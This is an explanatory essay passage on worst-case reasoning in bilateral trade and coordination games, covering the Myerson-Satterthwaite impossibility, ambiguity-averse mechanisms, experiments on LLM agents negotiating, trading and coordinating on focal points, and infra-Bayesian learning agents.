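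Economists have known since 1983 that such shading, as they call it, is hard to prevent. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved an impossibility theorem for buyers and sellers who maximise expected payoff. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, state it in terms of a *mechanism*, which is any set of rules that turns the players' reports into a trade and payments. In general, no mechanism can meet four conditions at once:

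- the players trade whenever the buyer's value is higher
- each player does best by reporting its value honestly, if the other does too
- no type expects to lose by taking part
- the mechanism doesn't need outside money on average.

The theorem applies when the players' values are independent and the two ranges overlap, with every value in each range possible.

A calculation with Nehama's ranges shows how large a subsidy is needed to meet the first three conditions, if both players believe that all values are equally likely. For honesty to be the buyer's best strategy, the price it pays can't depend on its own report. One way to arrange this is to charge the buyer the lowest value it could have reported and still got the item, and to pay the seller the highest value it could have reported and still sold. If the buyer's value is 38 and the seller's is 12, the buyer pays 20 and the seller receives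 30, so someone else must provide 10. The average subsidy is about 5.4, more than half of the average possible gain, and no other mechanism that meets those conditions needs less.

Without a subsidy, the players have to give up some trades. Under the budget condition that Liu and colleagues attribute to Myerson and Satterthwaite, the best mechanism for these beliefs realises about 91% of the possible gain. Liu and colleagues prove that the best mechanism secures at least half of the possible gain for every distribution, and that no higher share can be guaranteed. Earlier work had shown only that the guaranteed share was between about 32% and 74%.

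Min-then-max players who use prices of 20 and 30 realise 96% in the same example, more than any mechanism could get from players with these beliefs. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because players with beliefs wouldn't follow the plan. Under the plan, a buyer with a value of 31 bids 30. If the buyer thought the seller equally likely to ask 20 or 30, it would expect to gain 3.5 from bidding 30 and 5.5 from bidding 20, so it would bid 20.

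A single fixed price avoids the problem because neither player can gain by lying. Each player accepts the price if it is profitable and refuses it otherwise, whatever it believes. Liu and colleagues describe a result by Hagerty and Rogerson that suggests fixed prices are hard to avoid. It shows that, for several classes of trading rules, a mechanism must amount to posting a price, perhaps a random one, if honesty is always best, nobody ever loses and the seller receives the buyer's full payment.

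A rule this simple misses some trades. Segal-Halevi and Hassidim (2017), in *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices*, point out that a fixed price overcomes the impossibility only if we don't count trades that one side would refuse at that price. Even then, with *M* units of a good, or *M* kinds of goods, no truthful mechanism can guarantee more than 1/*M* of the best possible gain.

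### How ambiguity can help people trade

*Mechanism design with maxmin agents* (Wolitzky 2016) studies players who consider many probability distributions possible, a case between a precise belief and complete ignorance. Each player knows the range and average of the other's values but little else, and judges each report by its expected payoff under the worst of these distributions.

Put all values on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *c* be the seller's average value and *v* the buyer's. Wolitzky proves that a mechanism can achieve efficient trade without a subsidy exactly when

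[*c*/(1 − *c*)] ln(1/*c*) + [(1 − *v*)/*v*] ln(1/(1 − *v*)) ≥ 1.

| Seller's average | Buyer's average | Left-hand side | Is efficient trade possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.39 | Yes |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.03 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 | No |

Efficient trade is harder when the averages are further apart, even though there is more to gain. Players who are confident of a trade are more tempted to hold out for a better price.

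Wolitzky also gives a version for players with different ranges. With Nehama's ranges and averages of 30 for the buyer and 20 for the seller, the left-hand side is about 0.92, so full efficiency is impossible. If the averages were 28 and 22, the left-hand side would be about 1.02 and full efficiency would be possible.

Ambiguity helps because traders lose more by shading their reports. Suppose a buyer has a value of 0.9 and knows that the seller's average value is 0.5. In Wolitzky's mechanism, the worst distribution for the buyer is the one that makes a profitable trade least likely. If the buyer reports 0.9, that distribution puts the seller's value at either 0 or 0.9, and an average of 0.5 means the chance of 0 is 44%. If the buyer reports 0.8, the possible values are 0 and 0.8, and the chance of 0 falls to 37.5%. Shading therefore lowers the buyer's own estimate of its chance of making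 the most valuable trade, which is with a seller whose value is 0.

A buyer who thought every seller's value equally likely would worry much less. By reporting 0.8, it would lose only the trades with sellers between 0.8 and 0.9, which would have produced an average gain of 0.05. As the shading shrinks, this loss shrinks faster than the benefit of a lower price, so a little shading always leaves the buyer better off on average.

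Wolitzky's mechanism gives each player a share of the gain that depends on its own report, set so that the better price from shading exactly offsets the smaller chance of a trade. The shares are largest for the keenest buyer and the keenest seller. The condition above requires those two shares to add up to no more than the whole gain, so that the mechanism needs no outside money. With averages of 0.5, each of them gets about 31%, which leaves some of the gain over. With averages of 0.25 and 0.75, each would need about 54%, which together is more than the whole gain.

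When the seller's average is at least as high as the buyer's, a simpler *reference rule* also works. It sets a price between the two averages, and the players trade at that price if both accept it. If only one refuses, they trade at the refusing player's own value, as long as there is a gain from trading. For example, if the averages are 0.6 for the seller and 0.4 for the buyer, and the reference price is 0.5, a buyer with a value of 0.45 would pay 0.45 and gain nothing. The buyer is still willing to report honestly, because the seller's value might always be 0.6, and then the buyer could not gain from either an honest report or a lower one.

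That willingness is only indifference, which is a problem for the refined rules. Wolitzky adjusts both mechanisms to give such buyers a small share of the gain, so that honesty is never dominated. This isn't enough for min-then-max. Any report up to the buyer's value still has a worst payoff of 0, and a very low report gets the best price if the seller's value is 0. So a min-then-max buyer would report close to 0 and miss most of its trades.

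### What the players still need to know

Each of Wolitzky's players needs to know the other's average value, or at least a limit on how unfavourable it can be, so they are far from completely ignorant. Whoever sets the shares needs to know both averages. Wolitzky suggests that this knowledge could come from a common starting belief, if neither player knows what the other has since learned about the item.

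If players' beliefs are completely unrestricted, efficient trade is always possible, according to a result by De Castro and Yannelis that Wolitzky describes. Each player can regard a failed trade as the worst case whatever it reports, so it loses nothing by being honest. The same indifference supported honest bids under plain maximin, and min-then-max removes it for the same reason.

*Bilateral Bargaining in an Ambiguous Environment* (Bose and Mutuswami, 2012) shows that a very small amount of ambiguity is enough for almost efficient trade. The buyer has a definite belief about the seller's value but allows a small probability ε that it is wrong, with no limit on how wrong. A third party then offers a series of falling prices. At each price, the seller first chooses whether to withdraw the item. If the seller agrees to the price, the buyer can accept it or wait for the next one.

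A buyer who waits saves the difference between one price and the next. But in the worst case, the probability that the seller's value lies between those two prices, and that the seller will withdraw before the next offer, is at least ε. If ε is 5% and each step is 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1, the buyer accepts before its gain exceeds 0.01. The players therefore trade in nearly every case where the possible gain is not negligible, and the seller takes almost all of it.

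The method works by making the buyer imagine a new worst case at every step. Before the offers begin, the buyer might prefer to wait for a much lower price, but it abandons that plan each time it considers the next offer. Bose and Mutuswami say that a one-shot mechanism would generally do worse because it lets the buyer commit to a plan. A buyer that could bind itself in advance would gain the same advantage, because it could keep to its plan as the prices fell.

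## How much do real AI agents know or learn about each other's goals?

The trading models each fix in advance how much a buyer and a seller know about each other. Real AI agents don't match any of these models exactly. Many now run on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Unlike the players in Nehama's model, these agents can read what a counterpart writes and remember what it did, and they have learned from much the same human writing as the counterpart.

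### What agents disclose to each other

An agent's goals are simplest to learn when the agent states them. For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade and at what prices. The agents then bargained on the office messaging system without consulting anyone and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

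One agent said it was looking for any kind of bike and had up to $100 to spend. Another offered an old folding bike for $75, and they settled on $65. The seller had a good idea of what the buyer might pay before naming a price, whereas Nehama's seller would have known only the range of the buyer's possible values.

An agent may also learn who its counterpart is. *Diagon* (2026) describes a test market in which AI agents pay each other to do tasks. One version reveals each agent's model family to its partner, to test whether agents then favour their own family. Outside the laboratory, an agent might look up its counterpart's record. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists technical standards that let agents reach a resource, pay for it, and check another agent's identity and past behaviour, but none of these standards covers what the other agent wants.

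Knowing which model an agent runs on doesn't necessarily reveal its goals. All the agents in Project Deal ran on Claude, so a published specification of how Claude should behave would have described the agents buying and selling the bike equally well, but their goals came from the people they represented.

An agent's underlying model did affect how well it bargained. In two of the four parallel versions of the market, Anthropic secretly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, at random and with equal odds. For the same item, Opus earned an average of $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once the analysis allowed for the higher asking prices of the people who gave that instruction.

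### Agents may not know their own side's goals

In Nehama's model, each player knows its own type, but an agent acting for a person may not know what that person wants. For example, one Project Deal participant ended up with a snowboard identical to one they already owned.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how well agents knew the preferences of the people they represented. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and had an agent trade for them. They also ranked ten books. The agent's ranking agreed with its person's on 61% of pairs of books, while a random ranking would agree on 50%. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about their own participants, and that the agents traded well with the information they had. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025),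 a simulated market with AI agents on both sides, attributes users' losses to their agents' mistakes rather than to conflicts of interest between agent and user.

This limits what any counterpart can learn. Even a counterpart that could read a book-trading agent's intentions perfectly would learn only the agent's guess about its user's taste.

### Focal points

Agents can sometimes coordinate without learning anything about each other's goals. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people who can't communicate often choose an option that stands out, which he called a focal point. When two people have to name the same number between 1 and 100, they often choose 1, 50 or 100. LLMs learn from human writing, so the same options may stand out to them.

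Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested this with more than 20 models. They used 14 questions from an earlier experiment in Amsterdam and 14 from one in Nottingham, which together gave them a human comparison. Each question lists several options and comes in three forms:

- *Pick*: choose an option for yourself.
- *Guess*: guess which option your partner chose.
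- *Coordinate*: choose the same option as your partner, who is also trying to match you.

They ran each question 90 times per model, 30 times in each of three random orders of the options. To score the answers, they calculated the probability that two randomly chosen answers match and multiplied it by the number of options. If *n* answers include *m*(*j*) choices of option *j*, the probability of a match is

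Σ *m*(*j*)(*m*(*j*) − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)].

Random choice scores about 1, and complete agreement on a question with five options scores 5. The table shows average scores for humans and for two families of models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, with answers pooled within each family.

| Questions | Form | Humans | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam | Guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
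| Amsterdam | Coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham | Pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham | Guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham | Coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Models from the same family matched each other more often than humans did in every row except the last, where Qwen was slightly behind. Mixing families made agreement harder. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from Llama, Qwen and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss, the mixed group still compared well with humans on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse than them on the Nottingham ones.

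The "pick" rows suggest that much of this agreement arises without any attempt to coordinate. Humans scored close to 1 when they chose for themselves and much higher when they tried to match a partner, while Llama's scores rose only slightly. About four-fifths of Llama's agreement above chance in the "coordinate" form was already present in the "pick" form, compared with about 15% for humans. Similar models give similar answers, which helps a model coordinate with closely related models but is little evidence of how well it can predict an unfamiliar agent's choices.

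This fails on some questions. For example, one Nottingham question offers Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Most people who were trying to match chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. When the prompt told the models to answer as someone from Nottingham would, nearly all of them chose Saturday night and their score rose to 4.74.

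Another question lists the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People mostly guessed that their partner would choose 2000, but many models chose 1979, the only prime number. Both years are sensible focal points, so a person and a model could each choose one and still fail to coordinate.

A third question lists Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People converged on Florida. The models tended to take whichever option came first, which works only if both players see the same order. When a prompt recommended the option most unlike the others, almost all the models chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. In the "coordinate" form, this prompt brought their score to 2.86, close to the human score of 2.88.

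Aharon and colleagues varied how long two GPT-oss models reasoned before answering, and found that longer reasoning brought no clear improvement and sometimes made results worse. The larger model often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option anyway. This fits the earlier result that no amount of reasoning can distinguish two identical meeting places.

The models did not use a worst-case rule here, and none of the rules would have helped. In the question about times of the week, every match is worth 10 points to both players and every mismatch is worth 0. All five options therefore have the same sorted payoffs, and maximin, min-then-max and leximin all leave a five-way tie. The models also did not need to estimate their partner's preferences, because both players earned the same from any match.

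### Focal points when interests conflict

The same paper includes the Bargaining Table, a game in which the players have opposed interests. Two players occupy squares on a 9 × 9 board scattered with discs of different values. Each player separately assigns every disc to one player or the other. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player gets its value, but if they disagree, both lose 20% of it.

For a disc worth 10, the payoffs are:

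| A player assigns the disc to | Other player gives it up | Other player claims it |
|---|---|---|
| Itself | 10 | −2 |
| The other player | −2 | 0 |

Both choices have a worst payoff of −2. The refined rules then compare 10 with 0, so an agent that can't randomise claims the disc. Two such agents would claim every disc and lose 20% of the board's total value. In the street example, the same pull towards one's own favourite kept everyone at home once actions were unknown.

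The players can coordinate by assigning each disc to the nearest player. Aharon and colleagues compared two GPT-oss models' choices with those of students who had played the game in an earlier study. The models' choices most resembled this nearest-player strategy.

| Model | Model's average payoff | Human's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 28.5 | 18.8 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 28.5 | 32.0 |

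The larger model earned no more for itself, but the humans paired with it earned 70% more, largely because fewer discs were contested. Longer reasoning again made little difference. These players could see the whole board, so each knew exactly what the other wanted. They still needed a way to predict how the other would resolve the conflict, and they could use distance to do that.

In a final test, the models had to predict from a map where searchers had found each of 65 real missing hikers. Prompts that directed attention to possible focal points, such as trail junctions and streams, reduced the average error by at most 11 metres overall. They helped more in the 36 cases where the hiker had been near such a feature, with the best prompt reducing the average error from 2,580 to 2,410 metres.

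### Knowing the other side's goals and not using them

Bargaining gives agents more time to learn. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery time, model, colour and warranty. Each agent had its own private weights for the terms. In some trials, one or both agents also received a ranked summary of the other's priorities. Each of the four conditions had 100 trials, all with Qwen3-235B.

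The table puts each agent's result on a scale from 0, its walk-away point, to 1, its ideal contract.

| Who received the other side's priorities | Buyer | Seller | Total | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Giving both sides the information raised the total by only about 5%. When only the seller had it, the buyer did better and the seller did worse. The buyer's gain was more than three times its standard error, but the seller's loss was less than twice its standard error. So it is fairly clear that the information didn't help the seller, but less clear that it hurt the seller.

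Even the small rise in the total is uncertain, because it seems to leave out failed negotiations. If each failure counts as 0 for both sides, the total rises from 0.95 with no information to 0.99 when both sides are informed. In a second experiment that repeated these two conditions, the total calculated the same way falls from 1.05 to 1.01, because only 5% of the uninformed negotiations failed.

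Agents that were told the other side's priorities did take in that information. Cosentino and colleagues used another LLM to extract the agents' beliefs about the other side from their written reasoning. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers' beliefs about the seller's top five priorities were more than 70% accurate, which is modest given that the list was in their prompts. Uninformed agents also did better than chance, so they must have learned something from the conversation.

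The problem arose in the bargaining, where sellers made concessions and got little in return. A skilled negotiator gives way on terms that matter more to the other side and asks for something valuable in exchange. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior ended with almost the same price as sellers who got theirs.

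The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. Similarly, in Project Deal, an Opus agent opened at $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers bid, while a Haiku agent opened at $40 for the same stone and sold it for $35.

Cosentino and colleagues also made agents state, before each offer, what they would concede and what they wanted in exchange. This didn't bring the deals closer to efficiency, and among informed agents the share of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%.

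### Estimating preferences from offers and messages

Explicit calculation can make better use of the same kind of evidence. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) studied six parties negotiating over a sports facility. They had 24 rounds to agree on five issues, and only three of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to everyone.

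In their method, an agent starts with a list of hypotheses about another party's preferences. Each hypothesis says how much weight the party gives to each issue and which options it likes. After every offer *d* and message *z*, the agent updates the probability of each hypothesis *h*:

P(*h* | *d*, *z*) ∝ P(*d* | *h*) × P(*z* | *h*) × P(*h*).

An LLM converts each message into a simple signal, such as "this party cares about location". The probability of that signal under a hypothesis is the share of total weight the hypothesis gives to location. If one hypothesis gives location half the weight and another gives it a tenth, the signal is five times as likely under the first. An agent that began with even odds between them now gives the first a probability of five-sixths.

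Konishi and colleagues ran 500 negotiations with each method, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

| How agents estimate preferences | All six agree, if only the leader estimates | All six agree, if everyone estimates |
|---|---|---|
| From offers and messages | 46% | 62% |
| From offers alone | 45% | 56% |
| An LLM guesses the scores directly | 40% | 32% |

With no explicit estimation, all six parties agreed in 37% of negotiations. Most of the improvement came from offers, and messages added another six percentage points when everyone estimated. As in the car negotiations, fairly accurate estimates of the other side weren't enough by themselves. The LLM's direct guesses, shown in the last row, were almost as accurate on average as the full method, with a mean squared error of 163 against 159, but when every party relied on them, the parties agreed less often than with no estimation.

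This method also needs two things that a completely ignorant agent lacks. The first is a starting probability for every hypothesis, which the formula then updates. The second is a theory of how preferences lead to offers, which here is that each party begins by asking for a lot and gradually concedes.

### Learning to work with an unfamiliar partner

Researchers in *zero-shot coordination* study how agents can work with partners they did not train with. They often use versions of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points for delivering food. Agents that train only with copies of themselves tend to develop habits that fail with a partner whose habits differ.

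In *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026), the partners had hidden preferences as well as the shared goal. One kind of partner lost points for standing still, and another lost points for picking up dishes. The CooT agent learned from records of 36 agents, each trained as the ideal teammate for one such partner. It then played 50 rounds with each new partner. It started with no history and after that had a record of the last five rounds.

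CooT's results improved over about the first 15 rounds. It averaged 68.8 points across five kitchens, compared with 56.3 for the next-best method. On average it reached 57% of the score that a partner's ideal teammate achieved, ranging from 30% in one kitchen to 96% in another. When Wang and colleagues suddenly replaced the partner with one that had different preferences, CooT recovered within six rounds. In a separate test with 36 people, half chose it as the best of four teammates.

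It is harder for an agent to learn from its partner's actions when it can't see them. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) limited each agent's view to a small window around itself. Their system, PIP, continually estimates where the partner is and what it will do next. They tested it with 12 new partners in each of four kitchens.

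| Kitchen | PIP | Next-best method |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 249.0 | 165.5 |
| Hallway | 78.1 | 61.5 |
| Forced coordination | 25.4 | 24.0 |
| Ring | 125.8 | 77.3 |

The difference in the third kitchen is well within the margin of error. In the open kitchen, PIP's score fell to 181.6 without its estimates of the partner's position and behaviour. Those estimates had the most effect on its choices soon after the partner left its view, and less once the partner had been out of sight for a long time. Yang and colleagues also had 66 people play with PIP and two other systems, and the players scored highest with PIP.

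PIP predicts where its partner will go and what it will do, while CooT chooses its response directly from the partner's past behaviour. Neither system works out what its partner wants as a separate step. As in the format game, knowing what the counterpart will do is enough to coordinate.

The "new" partners in these tests were also not complete strangers. CooT's test partners came from the same pool of artificial agents as its training partners, so it already had a good idea of what kinds of partner to expect, which made it closer to Harsanyi's player than to Nehama's. The tests with people are better evidence about real strangers, but those people still shared the agent's goal of delivering food.

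### Where ignorance remains

The assumption that agents know nothing of each other's goals therefore fits poorly when they can talk or meet repeatedly, though it fits better at a first meeting. CooT begins with an empty record. The system in Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, chooses among several specialised ways of playing by inferring its partner's intentions, but it makes its first choice at random because it has nothing to infer from yet.

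In a smaller game from the same paper, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four signals. Bob gains a point if he guesses the number correctly, loses one if he guesses wrong, and gets 0 if he declines to guess. Each Alice learned her own code with a different Bob. If a new Bob thinks every code is equally likely, guessing in the first round has an expected payoff of −0.5, so he should decline. He sees the correct number after every round, so he can work out the code over 16 rounds. If they played only one round, he would have no reason to guess.

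Some agents have a reason to hide their goals. Konishi and colleagues assume messages are broadly truthful and leave bluffing for future work. A kitchen partner gains nothing by hiding its habits, but a buyer who admits how much it would pay may have to pay that much. In Project Deal, the traders were colleagues spending their employer's money, and Anthropic notes that it didn't set up the market to be especially competitive. Agents may be less open than the bike buyer was in a market where sellers exploit openness.

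Unfamiliar designs are a problem even when nobody conceals anything. Two Llama models can rely on their similarity, but a Llama model and a Qwen model have less in common, and a human has even less in common with either. Similarly, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes how agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but struggle when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers with separate goals and no clear hierarchy.

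The closest real case to Nehama's model is thus a single encounter between agents from different developers that can't communicate, as in the format game. Even these agents would probably have some expectations about each other from their training. But one agent might expect its counterpart to choose the most popular format while the other agent expects the oldest, much as people chose the year 2000 and models chose 1979, and neither would find out in time to change its choice.

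## Should an agent that can learn still reason from the worst case?

Two strangers who meet once and can't communicate remain ignorant of each other, but a single message can end that ignorance. As Nehama concedes, the model can't use such information, so it doesn't extend to games in which players take turns and learn about each other, or to the question of how much more information is worth to a player. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2021) have since proposed a solution concept for turn-by-turn games in which players needn't assign probabilities to what they don't know.

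### What one message does on the street

Players who follow the {LL, RR} equilibrium on the four-place street meet in 8 of the 16 pairs of starting points. If player 1 first announces where it will go, it names whichever of LL and RR is closer, player 2 goes there too, and they meet in all 16. In the eight pairs where they would have met anyway, they still meet at the same place, so neither player is worse off. Nehama doesn't study messages, so the calculations here and in the trading game are new.

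Player 2 has good reason to believe the message, because a player that expects the other to be at LL does best by going there too. "I'm going to LL" is also enough without revealing a goal. "I'm starting from L" would help only if player 2 knew which destination goes with that starting point.

Only one player should make an announcement, though, because if both announce at once, a player at LL and a player at RR name different places and are no better off than before.

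A worst-case listener also has to be certain that a message is true to act on it. Suppose player 2 starts at RR, hears "LL", and thinks player 1 might still go to RR. Player 2 could now miss player 1 at either destination, so both refined rules compare the best outcomes and keep player 2 at RR. If a meeting is worth 30 minus the distance walked, a player that maximises expected payoff would go to LL if it was more than 10/11 sure of the message, while the refined rules would keep it at RR whether it was 1% or 99.9% sure.

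### When a stated goal can mislead

In the trading game, a buyer gains by understating its value. Suppose the buyer states a value, the seller believes it, and they trade at that price unless the seller values the item more highly. In Nehama's ranges, the buyer's value is between 20 and 40 and the seller's is between 10 and 30. A buyer that values the item at 38 and says so pays 38 and gains nothing. If it says 30 instead, every possible seller accepts and it gains 8 for certain. Maximin and both refined rules therefore select 30.

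No offer guarantees a profitable trade for a buyer with a value of 28, so the refined rules choose differently. Under min-then-max, the buyer offers 10, because the seller willing to accept the least would take that price, leaving the buyer a gain of 18. Under leximin, with whole-number prices, the buyer offers 27, the profitable offer that the fewest sellers would refuse, though it gains only 1.

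A seller that knows how buyers choose their statements can't take those statements at face value. Min-then-max buyers say only 10 or 30, so the seller learns only whether the buyer's value is above 30. Nehama makes a similar point about the two-price equilibria, where naming one of the two prices reveals which side of a threshold one's value is on.

### Ruling out types

Even a truthful message can disrupt a worst-case plan. Suppose an agent will hear whether its counterpart is type 1 before choosing a format, and will get 0 against type 1 whatever it does.

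| The agent's choice | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSV | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| JSON | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Before the message, a min-then-max agent plans to use CSV because both formats have a worst payoff of 0 and CSV has the better best payoff. If the message rules out type 1, the worst payoff becomes 1 for CSV and 3 for JSON, so the agent switches to JSON. But its choice only affected its payoff if the counterpart wasn't type 1, so it has learned nothing relevant to the choice. This is *dynamic inconsistency*, which means that the agent plans one action for a situation and then prefers another when the situation arises.

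Leximin picks JSON both times. It ignores states in which the choice makes no difference, so a leximin agent can drop the types a message rules out without reversing its plan. This partly answers Nehama's concern about updating, although leximin's choice still depends on how the agent lists the remaining types.

Deleting types works only when the evidence rules them out. A high opening price rarely rules out any type of seller, but it is more likely to come from some types than from others, and a set of types without probabilities cannot represent that difference.

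### How infra-Bayesian updating works

*Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of learning and decision-making that combines probabilities with worst-case reasoning. Each hypothesis contains ordinary probabilities, but the agent may have no probabilities for the hypotheses themselves. The agent judges each plan by its expected payoff under the hypothesis that is worst for that plan.

Diffractor, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, illustrates the problem of updating with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". There are two hypotheses about its reward:

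- *Copy*: it gets 1 for naming the side that is showing and 0 otherwise.
- *Reverse heads*: if the coin shows tails, it gets 0.5 whatever it says. If the coin shows heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

Saying "tails" when the coin shows tails can only help, so the agent just has to plan what to say when it shows heads.

| Plan | Expected payoff under copy | Expected payoff under reverse heads | Worst case |
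|---|---|---|---|
| Name the side showing | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

If the agent doesn't randomise, its best plan is always to say "tails". But once the coin shows heads, an agent that updated each hypothesis in the usual way would find that either answer could yield 1 or 0, and it would no longer have a reason to follow its plan.

The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by keeping track of what the agent would have earned if it had seen something else.

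1. For each hypothesis, keep the probability of what the agent saw as a weight. Here the weight is 0.5 under both.
2. Calculate how much the outcomes that didn't happen would have contributed to the expected payoff, and record this as an *offset*. Tails would have contributed 0.5 under copy and 0.25 under reverse heads.
3. Rescale all the hypotheses together, so that a guaranteed payoff of 0 is still worth 0 and a guaranteed payoff of 1 is still worth 1. This doesn't change how the actions rank.
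4. Choose the action with the best worst-case score, where the score under each hypothesis is

weight × expected payoff after the observation + offset.

Before rescaling, "heads" scores 1 under copy and 0.25 under reverse heads, while "tails" scores 0.5 and 0.75. The worst score is 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so the agent says "tails", as it planned.

The offset can also bring back the ties that occur under plain maximin. Suppose the counterpart accepts either XML alone or both CSV and JSON, and announces which. The agent gets 2 from a match on CSV and 1 from a match on XML or JSON. Once the counterpart announces CSV and JSON, the XML hypothesis has no weight but an offset of 1, so every action scores 1 under it. Under the other hypothesis, CSV scores 2 and JSON scores 1. Both formats therefore have a worst score of 1, and the agent is indifferent between them even though it knows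 CSV is better.

Either refined rule would break this tie in favour of CSV. So would assigning prior probabilities to the two hypotheses, which infra-Bayesianism also allows. An agent without such a prior may therefore still need a tie-breaking rule after it has learned something.

### An agent that learns and one that refuses to

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a working infra-Bayesian agent for simple problems. They tested it on *bandits*, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, with unknown chances of a reward. They measured its *regret*, which here means the expected reward it gave up compared with the best policy for the true environment.

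In the first bandit, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 does so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism sets new probabilities every round, so past rewards don't predict future ones. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the worst cases, 0.3 and 0.4, and always picks arm 2. Its regret is at most 0.3 per round, while an agent that always picks arm 1 could have a regret of 0.5. The infra-Bayesian agent stays with arm 2 even if arm 1 keeps giving higher rewards. Aryal and colleagues intended this, because an adversary could be using arm 1's rewards as bait.

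This comparison is less impressive than the paper's title suggests. Each classical agent started out certain of one pair of probabilities, so it couldn't learn either. Aryal and colleagues note that a classical agent with a uniform prior would also pick arm 2. So the infra-Bayesian agent beat only classical agents whose badly chosen priors kept them from learning.

The second bandit does allow learning. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is also either safe or risky, and in a risky world the 0.7 arm occasionally loses the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which arm is the 0.7 arm, but not to whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents in the table assign probabilities to both and always choose the arm with the higher expected reward.

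| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with the wrong prior. When most worlds were safe, its median regret was about 100 times that of the Bayesian. Choosing the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret each round, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 rounds on that arm. The agent had worked out which arm gave the higher reward, then avoided that arm in case it contained a trap. Because it stopped using the arm, it never collected evidence that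 the arm was safe.

Nothing in the format game resembles a loss of 1,000, so an agent there has much less to gain from this kind of caution.

### When the other agent is learning too

A counterpart that also learns is harder to model than a bandit. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe the *grain of truth* problem. Suppose Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may lie outside it. If both play strategies outside the class, each faces an opponent it had ruled out.

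Kosoy and Pathak's learner uses hypotheses that describe the environment only in part, and an adversary fills in the rest. The learner tries to earn as much as an agent that knew the true hypothesis but not the adversary's choices. Kosoy and Pathak prove that for one family of such problems, an efficient algorithm can keep the total shortfall over *T* rounds to roughly √*T*, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Several slightly more general families are NP-hard, so they probably have no efficient algorithm.

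*Infra-Bayesian haggling* applies similar ideas to repeated games in which each agent knows its own payoffs but not necessarily anyone else's. An agent adopts the hypothesis with the highest guaranteed payoff, acts on it until the evidence contradicts it, and then moves on to the next. If any hypothesis on its list is true, the agent's long-run payoff is at least what that hypothesis guarantees, as long as no early mistake is irreversible.

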